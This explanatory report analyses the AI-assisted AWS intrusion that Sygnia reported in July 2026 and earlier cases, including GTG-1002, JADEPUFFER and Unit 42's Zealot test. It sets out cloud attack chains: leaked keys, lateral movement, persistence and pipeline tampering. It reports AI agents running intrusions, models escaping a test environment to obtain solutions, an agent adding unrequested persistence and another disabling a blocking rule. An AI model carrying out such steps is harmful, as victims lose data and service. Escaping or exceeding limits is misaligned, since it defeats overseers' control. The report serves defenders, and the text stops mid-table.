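# The AI-assisted cloud intrusion reported by Sygnia in July 2026

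## What Sygnia reported, and how a cloud account can be broken into

In July 2026 the Israeli security firm Sygnia published *Inside an AI-Assisted Cloud Attack: Familiar Techniques at Unfamiliar Speed*, a case study of a break-in at a company it did not name. An attacker seeking money obtained one key to the company's account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Within about 72 hours the attacker had broad control of what the company ran there, apparently with the help of AI agents. None of the methods was new, but the case drew attention because of its speed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, a lone attacker would have needed weeks without such help.

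Accounts differ on whether the attacker succeeded in extorting the victim. OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* reports that the extortion succeeded, while ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026) mentions only an attempt. Sygnia did not identify a particular AI model, according to *Incident 1586*, the case's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI.

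Sygnia is an incident response firm, which companies hire to investigate intrusions, remove the intruder and restore services. Veterans of Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, founded it in 2015, and Sygnia says it has belonged to Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, since 2018. Temasek paid $250 million, according to one person familiar with the deal cited in Calcalist's *Temasek Acquires Cyber Consulting Company Sygnia*. Fees for such work start at tens of thousands of dollars and can reach a million for a long and complex case, according to an older profile, Globes' *The Tel Aviv company that is paid millions to stop cyber criminals*. Sygnia investigated this intrusion itself, so its staff saw evidence that outsiders have not. It also sells services to companies that worry about fast attacks, which is a reason to look closely at how it reached its conclusions about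 AI.

### What a company rents from AWS

A company that moves to Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing and storage in Amazon's data centres instead of buying servers, and controls them over the internet. AWS's *Overview of Amazon Web Services* (2024) lists dozens of services, a few of which matter here.

An online shop on AWS can keep its product photos, invoices and backups as files in S3, the storage service, which holds them in large folders called buckets. It can keep customer and order records in RDS, the database service, and run its own programs on rented virtual machines (EC2) or in ECS, which runs containers. A container packages a program with everything it needs, so the shop can start ten identical copies on a busy day and go back to two at night. When a customer pays, the checkout program puts a message in a queue (SQS), and the warehouse program retrieves it when ready for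 the next order.

These programs need passwords to reach one another. The shop can store them in Secrets Manager or Parameter Store, two AWS services that return them on request. A secret is any stored credential that opens another system, such as a password, key or token.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the intruder in Sygnia's case touched every one of these services. Their convenience also helps an intruder. A command that sets the number of containers to zero takes the shop offline, and it is as easy to give as one that sets the number to ten.

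The shop also has a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline, the automated system that builds, tests and deploys its software. When a developer saves a change in the code repository, often on an outside service such as GitHub, the new version is live minutes later. The pipeline needs permission to replace running programs, so anyone who can alter the files that control it can get their own code into the shop without logging in to a server. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes a case in which attackers went from a developer's own environment to full administration of the cloud in less than 72 hours, partly by abusing the trust between a CI/CD provider and a cloud platform. The intruder in Sygnia's case also reached code repositories and pipelines, according to Express Computer's *AI supercharges cloud attacks*.

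### Permissions and keys

AWS receives each instruction as a request to an interface, whether it comes from an employee clicking a button on a web page or from a program. IAM (identity and access management), the part of AWS that decides which identity may do what, handles each request in two steps, according to AWS's *How IAM works*. First it checks the credentials to establish which identity made the request. Then it looks up the policies that apply to that identity and to the resource involved.

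A request fails unless a policy allows the action. Even then, it fails if the company has set an outer limit on permissions that doesn't include the action, or if any policy expressly denies it. Permissions are fine-grained, so an employee who can delete one kind of IAM object needs a separate permission to delete another kind. These rules generally don't restrict the root user, the login that came with the account, inside its own account.

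People sign in with a password and, if the company follows AWS's advice, a second factor such as a code from a phone. Programs often use an access key, which lets them act in the account with the rights of the key's owner. The key is a pair of strings, an identifier and a secret, and a program needs both to sign its requests. Access keys are long-term credentials, so a copied key works until someone disables it, and AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* calls users with access keys "an account security risk". AWS prefers that customers use roles, which are sets of rights that a trusted person or program takes on temporarily, with credentials that expire.

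Companies still use access keys, and the keys leak through ordinary mistakes. *How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover* (Rudgers, 2026) explains that developers write them into scripts, copy them into pipelines, accidentally publish them in code repositories, or leave them forgotten in storage buckets. Rudgers works in marketing for a cloud security vendor, but AWS gives much the same warnings. In the intrusion Sygnia reported, the attacker got the key through a weakness in an internet-facing application.

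### Why credentials matter more than malware

An intruder on an office network usually has to install malicious software on a machine and keep it hidden. An intruder in a cloud account often doesn't need to, because anyone with a valid key can use the same interface the owner uses to copy a database or start a server. IAM treats whoever holds the key as its owner, and by default the key works from anywhere. Each request includes the internet address it came from, but access is limited to certain addresses only if someone at the company has written a policy with that condition.

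After an earlier intrusion, AWS said its services had "operated as designed throughout the incident", according to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*. That intrusion began with keys the victim had left in a public bucket, so the statement is accurate, though it sounds evasive.

An access key with few rights can lead an attacker to one with many. Suppose a marketing analyst at the shop writes a script that draws sales charts and posts it in a public repository with an access key still inside. The key only allows its holder to read the files in one bucket. A stranger copies the key and asks to read the bucket, and IAM approves the request because the signature is valid and a policy allows the read. Among the sales files is an old settings file, saved there by a developer, that contains the password to the orders database. The stranger logs in to the database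 and finds a table with the settings of the tool that deploys new versions of the shop, including that tool's access key. The tool has the right to start servers, replace programs and add IAM users, so the stranger uses its key to add a user.

Nothing malfunctioned, and no policy gave the analyst's script any power over servers. An auditor who read the policies one by one might have found them all reasonable. The attacker gained that power through secrets that people had left where someone with a weaker credential could reach them. Security staff call this lateral movement, the use of access to one system to reach others. The added user is a form of persistence, which is any change that lets an attacker return after the defenders have closed the first way in, so deleting the analyst's key at this point would achieve very little.

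The chain can also break if the database accepts connections only from inside the company's own network. Many companies set this restriction, which makes the password useless until the intruder controls a machine there. But real attackers do find ways to turn limited access into wider access. Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS* describes a November 2025 case that the security firm Sysdig reconstructed. The leaked credentials belonged to a user with limited rights who could change the code of a small program that ran with very broad rights. The attacker rewrote the program to return an administrator's keys, and went from the leaked credentials to administrator rights in less than ten minutes.

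### What the activity log records

Investigators piece together such a path mainly from CloudTrail, the AWS service that records what users, roles and services do in an account. Every customer gets a searchable history of the past 90 days by default, and AWS sells longer storage. Each record gives the identity behind the request, the time, the action, the internet address it came from and the "user agent", the name of the software that sent it. According to AWS's guide to the records, failed requests leave an error message, so investigators can also see when an intruder tried to do things that a key didn't permit.

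A sample record in AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* shows a user named Mary_Major turning on logging from a command-line tool. The record includes her user name, her access key's identifier and the fact that she had not used a second authentication factor. It would look the same if someone else had used her key, except that the IP address or the time might seem odd to someone who knew her habits.

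CloudTrail also has gaps. By default it records management events, such as the creation of a user or a server, but not "data events", such as the reading of a file in S3. Customers have to switch those on and pay extra for them, and AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* warns that a busy bucket can quickly produce thousands of entries. In the shop example, CloudTrail would therefore not record the theft of the settings file by default. It would also not record the database login, which goes to the database without passing through AWS's interface. The first clear sign in CloudTrail would be a new user, with the deployment tool named as its creator.

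A record also has no field showing whether a human or a language model composed the request. Investigators have to infer that from patterns. Express Computer lists one such pattern among Sygnia's indications of AI, the use of several credentials from one address at nearly the same moment.

### Old techniques and new flaws

Investigators compare intrusions using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of known attack techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal. Discovery includes finding out which buckets and users exist, Credential Access includes stealing a password from a settings file, Execution means running the attacker's code on the victim's machines, and Collection means gathering the data to be stolen. According to Express Computer, all the techniques in Sygnia's case were in the catalogue, most of them under these four headings.

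The attacker did not use a zero-day either, which is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Defenders could in principle have recognised every step, because other attackers had taken it before. But no supplier's update would have fixed a key with too many rights.

### How an AI agent works, and three degrees of AI use

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. A developer can make it an agent by connecting it to an ordinary program that supplies a goal and tools, such as a command line. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, which the model then uses to produce its next request. This repeats until the model's output contains no tool request, or until a person or a preset limit stops it. Nobody has to write out the steps beforehand, because each request can depend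 on earlier results. For example, if a request to list an account's users is denied, the denial becomes part of the text, and the model's next request will probably use a different method.

Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found this cycle of acting, checking and re-planning in an intrusion where the attacker had left the tactical work to agents. AWS recorded an AI agent on a decoy server completing 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error, or about one every eight seconds (Faisal, 2026, *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*). At that speed, a mistake delays an attack very little. In the Sysdig case, HotHardware reports, the attacker's requests included account numbers that did not exist, and the attack continued despite the errors.

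Attackers differ in how much of the work they leave to such a loop. An attack is AI-assisted if a person runs it and uses a language model for parts of the work. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, summarizes public reporting in its *Cyber Brief (July 2026)* (2026), which includes a probable example. A group with likely links to China used Claude Code, an American coding tool, and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to support break-ins and phishing against several Asian governments.

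In an agentic attack, the model runs tools in a loop, reading the results and choosing its next step toward goals set by a person. The brief describes JADEPUFFER as agentic. This is researchers' name for an extortion operation that a language model drove, from stealing credentials to destroying databases and demanding a ransom.

An autonomous attack is an agentic one that no person steers between the first instruction and the result. The closest example in the brief came from a test of OpenAI models rather than from criminals. The models got out of their closed environment and broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained solutions to the test.

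There is no firm line between agentic and autonomous attacks. In September 2026 Google described an attacker who, once inside a victim's cloud, used a single written prompt and a library of preset instructions to start a process that collected thousands of logins in under six hours, largely without supervision. Google still said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*. A person had written the prompt and the instructions, but the definition above allows for a first instruction, so the collecting of logins would come close to autonomous, though the break-in before it would not. Sygnia does not claim that much autonomy. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it refers to "AI-assisted or agentic workflows", which leaves open how much of the work the attacker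 handed over.

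## AI in real intrusions before the report, November 2025 to early July 2026

Attackers handed a rapidly growing share of their work to language models in the year or so before Sygnia's report. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said that in March 2025 attackers were copying text out of chatbots to build malware and phishing messages. He said they used Claude Code to write scripts faster after its release. By July 2026 Sysdig was describing an extortion attack in which a model seemed to carry out almost every step.

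### Help with single tasks

In October 2025 the security firm Volexity reported that a group with suspected links to China was using language models to assist its operations. Volexity was highly confident of this but acknowledged that no single piece of evidence proved it. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the firm relied on several oddities taken together, including decisions that made no sense and the pace and variety of the campaigns.

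A case from the same stage appeared later, in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026). On 24 August 2025, unknown attackers planted malware in Nx, a popular package of tools for software developers. An employee at an unnamed company opened a code editor with an Nx plugin, which updated itself and ran the malware. The malware then prompted an AI tool already installed on the employee's machine to find settings files and list their locations. The malware also stole the employee's GitHub token and posted it in a public repository.

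The rest of the attack used ordinary tools. Two days later, a group that Google calls UNC6426 searched the company's GitHub account with a program made for extracting secrets from CI/CD pipelines and found a service account's credentials. The next day it used that account to get temporary AWS credentials, which was possible because the company had configured AWS to trust its GitHub pipeline. The pipeline's role could create other roles, so the group created one with full administrator rights. It copied files from S3, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's private code public. The company noticed the intrusion three days after the first compromise and quickly removed the group's access.

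This is the 72-hour case mentioned earlier. In its summary, Google says language models automated the move from the developer's machine to the cloud, but in the detailed account a model helps only with the search for files on the first day. So a group with ordinary tools could already take over an AWS account in three days, the same length of time that drew attention to Sygnia's case.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

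In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and spent ten days tracing it. It published the results that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes works for the Chinese state, had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

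The group had built a framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical jobs, passed them to several instances of Claude, stored the results and used them to set the next jobs. Claude did much of this work with open-source security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. The operators had misled Claude about who they were and what the work was for.

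In one example Anthropic gives, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the systems behind it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours logging in to a database with stolen credentials, extracting the user accounts, creating a new account for later access and sorting the data by its intelligence value. The operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and deciding what to keep. People also decided when Claude could use stolen credentials to reach further systems. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

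Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first announced the rate as thousands per second and corrected it the next day.

The estimate leaves out the work of building the framework, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part and was done by humans. Klein also thought the same operation would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. He declined to call it fully agentic because a person reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude began testing them. Under the definitions given earlier, the operation counts as agentic but not autonomous.

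Claude also often overstated its findings. It sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a major discovery, so the operators had to check everything, which slowed them down. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said the techniques were off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. He also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses) that let other organisations check their own systems. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, gave the company credit for going public but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to step in.

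Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* had similar doubts. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to accept and thought that existing scripts could be similarly efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, called the attacks themselves trivial but was alarmed that a model had largely coordinated them. The Stack quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accusing Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

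LeCun's charge concerns Anthropic's motives and has little bearing on what happened. The complaint about evidence is harder to answer, because nobody outside the company can recalculate the 80 to 90% figure, and any such figure depends on what counts as a piece of work. A model that sends several requests per second will account for nearly all the requests, even if a person makes every important choice. The examples in which a person worked for a few minutes and the model ran for several hours are more informative. Anthropic could also see how the attackers used Claude, while nobody investigating the later intrusions had that kind of access.

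### Administrator rights in eight minutes

In the Sysdig case mentioned earlier, an intruder with leaked keys rewrote a small program to gain administrator rights. The intrusion took place on 28 November 2025, two weeks after Anthropic's report. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) reconstructs it from CloudTrail logs.

Within six minutes the intruder had looked through the account and tried to take on several roles whose names suggested wide powers, succeeding in three of five attempts. At eight minutes the intruder began replacing the program's code. The intruder needed three versions because the first targeted adminGH, a user who had no administrator rights despite the name. The last version created keys for a real administrator, and at eleven minutes the intruder used them to add a new administrator account as a way back in.

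The published timeline shows nothing for the next 47 minutes. The intruder then spent almost an hour running AI models at the victim's expense, reading secrets and trying to rent powerful graphics servers. Five attempts to start the largest type failed because AWS had none available. The intruder did start a smaller one, which cost $32.77 an hour, but shut it down after five minutes. Brucato and Clark do not know why. The attack ended after one hour and 51 minutes, when the intruder lost access.

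Brucato and Clark count 19 identities in the attack. Five are users, and the other 14 are sessions in which the intruder took on one of six roles. The intruder therefore controlled 11 distinct users and roles, still a large number for two hours. Spreading the requests over them, and changing the internet address from one request to the next, made the activity harder to follow.

Sysdig never saw a prompt, so its case for AI rests on what the intruder left behind:

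- The rewritten program appeared within minutes, with explanatory comments in Serbian and careful handling of errors.
- The intruder tried to enter accounts numbered 123456789012 and 210987654321, neither of which belonged to the victim's organisation.
- One script would have downloaded training code from a GitHub repository under Anthropic's name, but no such repository exists.
- The intruder named one session "claude-session".

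A careless person might type a run of digits as a placeholder or name a session after Claude, but the invented repository is harder to explain without a model. Even so, it mainly suggests that a model wrote the script, and is weak evidence of who chose the steps of the attack. Brucato and Clark think a model also helped make decisions during the attack. But Sysdig later described a different intrusion, in May 2026, as the first it had captured in which an agent directed the attack, so "AI-assisted" is the safer label for the November case.

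Amazon replied that its services had worked as designed and attributed the breach to the victim's misconfigured buckets. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo agreed in Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*, calling the exposed keys a "mundane error". The victim had made a second mistake by giving administrator rights to a program that a user with few privileges could edit, which made the leaked keys much more useful to the attacker.

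### A test in a deliberately weak cloud

Anthropic's report left open whether an agent could get through a cloud environment without a person at each decision point. In spring 2026 Unit 42 published a test of this. Its researchers set up an isolated environment in Google's cloud, planted weaknesses in it and ran a system of agents they called Zealot against it. They used a single short prompt to instruct the system to copy sensitive data out of BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large datasets.

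A supervising agent kept the full record of the attack and decided what to do next. It instructed three specialist agents, one each for networks, web applications and cloud permissions. Each specialist received only its next task and reported significant findings to the supervisor. Unit 42 had also tried letting agents work without a supervisor, but they repeated or undid one another's work.

The network agent found a neighbouring network with a server that ran a web application. The second agent used a flaw in the application to obtain the server's cloud credentials. The cloud agent used these to list the datasets and picked one labelled "production", but Google's cloud denied it access. The agent then exported the data to a new storage bucket, found that it could not read the bucket either, and gave itself permission to do so. This worked because the server's account had rights it should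 not have had.

The system was less reliable than this route suggests. The network agent often examined at length irrelevant addresses that a human could dismiss at a glance, and the researchers had to break some loops by hand. Once, an agent placed its own login keys on a machine it had broken into so that it could return, although the prompt had not asked it to maintain access. Unit 42 calls this a sign of "emergent intelligence". That seems generous, since human intruders routinely do the same and a model could have learned it from accounts of their attacks.

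Unit 42 had planted the weaknesses, so a path to the data was certain to exist, whereas an attacker in a real company's cloud may find none.

### An agent at work in May 2026

Sysdig's next case included a record of the commands themselves. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes how, on 10 May 2026, an attacker entered a server through a known flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a browser. Half a minute after connecting, the attacker began searching the server for credentials, and found two that worked in the cloud. The first request to AWS came about an hour later. The attacker used the stolen credentials to fetch a login key from Secrets Manager, making 12 requests over 22 seconds from 11 internet addresses. The attacker then used the key to log in to a gateway server to the internal network. In eight sessions there, lasting 113 seconds in all, the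 attacker copied the structure and contents of an internal database.

Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the times in the published timeline add up to about 69 minutes. The difference matters little for defenders, who would have had to notice and stop the last stage within two minutes.

Nobody disputes that software sent these commands. Clark asks whether someone wrote them in advance or a model composed them during the intrusion, and four signs suggest a model did. The commands included a comment in Chinese, meaning roughly "see what else we can do", which a finished script would hardly need. They also put markers between results and shortened long outputs, which helps a model that has to read everything as text. Finally, the attacker took a password from one result and used it in a later command.

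The remaining sign is weaker than Clark suggests. The attacker copied six tables by name, although nothing on the gateway server showed what the database was for. Most of the names fit Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, but no version of Langflow has a table called "credential". Clark concludes that a model supplied the names from general knowledge. But the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds before copying the first one, and may have read the names there. Either an agent or a well-made script could do that.

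Clark attributes only the work after the break-in to an agent. Most of the hour before the first AWS request was a pause, and Clark suggests that the attacker was moving the stolen credentials from one set of tools to another. A person may well have done this. *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own* (Alger, 2026) presents the attack as driven entirely by AI, which goes beyond the evidence.

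According to Clark, the change is mainly in cost. An attacker using scripts has to prepare one for each kind of target, while an attacker using an agent pays for little more than computing time to go after a new target.

### JADEPUFFER

On 1 July 2026, days before Sygnia's report, Sysdig published *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), which describes what Sysdig considers the first extortion attack that a language model ran from start to finish. The attacker, also called JADEPUFFER, got in through a known flaw in Langflow that let anyone run code on an exposed server without logging in.

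The agent searched that server for passwords, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to paid AI models. It looked for other systems nearby and opened a file store that still had its default password. It also set up a task that contacted the attacker's server every half hour. The real target was a separate production server with a database and Nacos, a service that stores the settings of a company's other programs. The agent logged in to this database with the password for its most powerful account. Sysdig does not know where the password came from, and a person may have supplied it.

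The best evidence that an agent was at work is how it recovered from errors. At 19:34:24 it added an administrator account for Nacos, and twelve seconds later a login with that account failed. The agent then ran new code that tested two possible causes at once. Thirty-one seconds after the failure, it deleted the account and created it again, preparing the stored password by another method. The next login worked. Later the agent tried to delete a database but failed because other data depended on it, and its next piece of code switched off the rule that had blocked the deletion.

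Each correction fitted the particular fault, which a fixed script could manage only if its author had foreseen that fault. A person typing by hand could not have diagnosed the login problem and written 15 lines of code in half a minute. The timing does not rule out someone who watched the agent and could have stopped it. But Clark counts more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining why the next step was worthwhile, and a person would probably have added little to most of them.

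The agent encrypted 1,342 Nacos settings, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Its script generated a random encryption key and showed it once on the screen, but did not save it or send it anywhere. According to Clark, the victim therefore could not have recovered the settings even by paying. This was a serious error for the attacker too, because an extortionist normally needs victims to believe that payment will help.

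According to a comment in the code, the agent had backed up the data before deleting whole databases, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a well-known example from developers' documentation, but it also belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years. Either the model reproduced the address from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger, or the attacker controls the wallet. Clark cannot tell which, because Sysdig never saw the attacker's instructions to the agent.

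Some details suggest that the Langflow server was a decoy that researchers had set up to observe attackers. Clark writes that the agent saved a stolen file in a "jail" and that it read and acted on planted text. If the server was a decoy, the first half of the attack harmed nobody, but Clark says the database server belonged to a real victim.

The attack's speed struck outside experts more than its methods did. Security consultant John Bambenek pointed out in TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns* that the flaw used to break in was already public and probably well enough documented to exploit. Sysdig later reported that the same operator had moved on to destroying trained AI models, which are hard to replace without a copy.

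### What was new by 8 July 2026

Attackers got in through leaked keys, default passwords, known flaws and accounts with too many permissions, all of which they had used long before language models. UNC6426 took over an AWS account within three days, but that speed was not new either, and the model it used only searched for files.

AI models had begun to choose more of the steps in an attack. In the GTG-1002 campaign, people still approved each move into a new phase. By May 2026 Sysdig had good evidence that a model had composed commands during an attack, and in JADEPUFFER a model seems to have corrected its own failures as well. Errors were still common, but they no longer reliably protected the victim. False findings had slowed the GTG-1002 operators, whereas the lost key in JADEPUFFER made the damage worse.

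The intrusion Sygnia reported combined agents, broad control of a company's AWS account and extortion, which none of these earlier attackers had done. The November intruder seemed mostly interested in computing power, the May intruder copied a database, and JADEPUFFER's extortion centred on a single server. Like Sysdig, Sygnia had to infer the use of AI from traces in the victim's systems, because it could not see the model's activity as Anthropic could in 2025.

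## The 72-hour intrusion, step by step

### The first key

No published account explains the weakness in the internet-facing application that gave the intruder the first access key. Sygnia found no zero-day, so the weakness was probably either a known flaw that the company had not fixed or a mistake in its own code or settings.

Mistakes in settings are common enough that attackers search for them in bulk. Web applications often read their passwords and keys from a settings file on the same server, and a badly configured server will send that file to anyone who requests it. In an earlier extortion campaign investigated by Unit 42, attackers scanned more than 230 million targets for such files. The files they collected from 110,000 domains contained over 90,000 different settings, about 7,000 of which belonged to organisations' cloud services. Unit 42 also faulted the victims for using long-lived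 credentials and granting more rights than necessary. The intruder in Sygnia's case may have found the key in a file like this, or may have had to break into the application first.

The key opened only one of the company's AWS accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Large companies usually divide their systems among several accounts, partly so that a break-in at one does not spread to the rest. A key from one account does not work in another unless someone has linked the two. But an intruder can still get into the second account if an employee has saved a credential for it in the first. The intruder later used four keys tied to different accounts, according to Rankiteo's *AWS*, a repost of a story from Cybersecurity News. It is unclear from the story whether these were separate AWS accounts or separate users within one.

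### Four kinds of work at once

With the first key, the intruder began searching for secrets, creating ways to return, copying databases and disrupting services. These four activities ran at the same time. Elektrine's *Sygnia*, a summary of the report on a social media site, describes the attack as a sequence that starts with credential theft and ends with disruption, while Rankiteo describes overlapping waves. Both accounts can be right if the sequence shows when each activity first appeared, because the intruder kept stealing credentials after the later activities had begun.

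Stealing and setting up a way back in at the same time gave the intruder some protection. If the theft had come first, defenders could have shut the intruder out by disabling the stolen key before there was another way in. As it was, defenders who noticed the theft early would probably have found new users already in the account.

The published accounts list the company's weaknesses for the intrusion as a whole, so matching a weakness to a particular step takes some inference.

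### The search for secrets

The intruder looked for secrets in S3 buckets, the databases behind the company's applications, Secrets Manager and Parameter Store. Each new secret could give access to a system that the first key did not.

The secrets in the buckets were in plain text, so anyone allowed to read the files could use them. The application databases held API keys, which let one program use another program's service. An online shop, for example, might keep the key to its payment provider in its database. An intruder who copies that key can reach a system outside AWS.

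The company kept its other secrets in AWS Secrets Manager, as AWS recommends. Secrets Manager encrypts what it stores, but it decrypts a secret for any identity that has permission to read it, and the intruder controlled identities with that permission. How many secrets the intruder could read therefore depended on how narrowly the company had granted access. A program that needs one password should be able to read only that one, but developers often grant access to all of them to save work later.

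Attackers automated this kind of search well before the current AI agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Tales From The Cloud Trenches* (2024) describes automated attempts to list the secrets, buckets and archives of several AWS customers, probably with leaked access keys. Listing secrets is easier than using them, because an intruder also has to work out which system each one opens and what it permits there. According to Express Computer, the intruder in Sygnia's case kept track of many identities and their permissions, and adapted each step to newly found systems instead of following a fixed plan.

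### Ways to return

The intruder created new IAM users and new access keys, which would keep working after the company disabled the stolen key. A new key for an existing user is hard to spot because it can look like a routine replacement. AWS allows each user two keys so that a company can replace an old one without interrupting its programs.

Adding users is an old method too. Another instalment of Datadog Security Labs' series *Tales from the cloud trenches* describes attackers who created several IAM users and gave them administrator rights, either directly or by adding them to a group. Sometimes they also tried to set a password for a new user so that they could log in through AWS's web page. All of this requires an identity with the right to create users or keys, which few programs need. In the Sygnia case, at least one identity within the intruder's reach must have had that right.

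The intruder also opened reverse shells on EC2 servers and in ECS containers. In a reverse shell, the victim's machine connects to the attacker's machine and carries out the commands it receives. An outgoing connection like this is more likely to get through, because companies usually block incoming connections much more strictly. A reverse shell uses no access key, so it keeps working even if the company disables every key. An intruder with a shell on a server that has a role can usually also obtain new credentials, because AWS gives such a server temporary credentials for the programs running on it.

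A shell in a container disappears when the company replaces the container, which may happen several times a day. To get around this, the intruder also modified deployment files, which specify what to install and start. If nobody notices the change, the company reinstalls the intruder's code every time it releases a new version.

Defenders had to find all of these changes. Disabling the keys would have left the shells in place, and restarting the containers would have removed some shells but not the new users. The weak monitoring that Sygnia found presumably gave the intruder more time to make more changes.

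### Copying the databases

The intruder copied data from the company's RDS databases. No published account reveals what the data was or how much the intruder took. The AI Incident Database describes the data only as sensitive information.

A database normally requires its own login, so the intruder probably found database passwords during the search for secrets, or took over a program that was already connected. If the databases accepted connections only from inside the company's network, the intruder could have connected through a shell on one of the company's servers.

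According to Rankiteo, the intruder ran hundreds of different queries across the databases. Stealing a database by copying it whole takes far fewer, which suggests that the intruder was also using the databases to learn how the company's systems fitted together. The API keys in the application databases also helped the intruder search for more secrets.

An extortionist can also use stolen data to threaten the victim. Rapid7 observed a group called Crimson Collective in two cases that began much like this one, with long-term access keys, new users and wider permissions. The group then used AWS's own services to copy out valuable data and sent the victim an extortion note. Crimson Collective seems to have relied on the data for its threat. The intruder in Sygnia's case also had stolen data, but pressured the company mainly by interfering with its services.

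### Each new credential restarted the work

According to Elektrine, the intruder repeated the whole process with every new credential. *One Hacker, 72 Hours, and an Extorted AWS Environment* (2026), an article from the security vendor Secure.com, likewise describes four repeatable workflows that the intruder ran on each new piece of access. Each time, the intruder checked what the credential opened, searched there for more secrets, created another way to return and found out what could be disrupted.

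In the earlier online shop example, the stranger used the deployment tool's key to add a user and then stopped. In a cycle like this one, the stranger would also use that key to search for more secrets. One secret might be a token for the shop's code repository, and a file in that repository might contain an access key for a second AWS account, where the stranger could start searching again.

The spread of a search like this depends on how many new, usable credentials each one leads to. If every credential leads to two more, the intruder who starts with one has 63 after five rounds. If only every second credential leads to another, the intruder ends up with two on average, including the first. Many credentials open the same systems, so growth slows as the intruder runs out of new places to look. A company can still gain a lot by removing even some of its scattered secrets, because when each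 credential leads to about one more, a small reduction can stop the spread.

Speed also matters because software can try every credential, while a person working by hand has to choose which to try first and will probably never get to the unpromising ones. Defenders start later and have to disable credentials faster than the intruder finds new ones.

### GitHub, Bitbucket and the pipelines

The intruder, who had started in AWS, also reached the company's CI/CD pipelines and its code on GitHub and Bitbucket, a similar service. The group UNC6426, described earlier, moved in the opposite direction, from GitHub into AWS.

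A code repository can give an intruder much more than one more server would, since a server provides only its own data and whatever credentials are on it. The repository shows how the company's applications work and which systems they connect to, so the intruder has less to discover by trial and error. It may also contain old secrets. When a developer deletes a password from a file, the earlier version stays in the repository's history, and the password still works unless someone has changed it.

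Pipelines are even more valuable to an intruder, because one pipeline may be able to replace the code of twenty applications, and it often holds the passwords they use. The pipeline makes changes under its own identity, so an intruder's change looks much like an ordinary software update in the activity log. According to Elektrine, Sygnia found that the company had given its pipelines too many permissions, and Rankiteo adds that secrets were exposed in them.

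Access to code repositories also makes an intruder harder to remove. AWS IAM doesn't control who can log in to GitHub or Bitbucket, which each have their own users, tokens and activity logs. The company could therefore have deleted all of the intruder's AWS users and still left the intruder able to edit its code. It would also have had to check that code before using it to rebuild anything, because installing altered code would compromise a clean server.

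Unit 42 later described another intrusion in which AI agents started unauthorised builds in a victim's pipelines. The published accounts of Sygnia's case mention altered deployment files but not whether the intruder changed the applications themselves. They also mention no harm to the victim company's customers through its software.

### Extortion without encryption

Having gained control of these systems, the intruder showed the company what that control could do. Infosecurity Magazine lists four impact actions. Using the online shop as an example, their effects would be roughly these:

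| Impact action | What happens at the shop | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Denying access to S3 buckets | Product photos and invoices still exist, but nobody can open them | Yes, by removing the rule that denies access |
| Limiting ECS services to zero containers | The checkout program stops | Yes, by raising the limit and starting the containers again |
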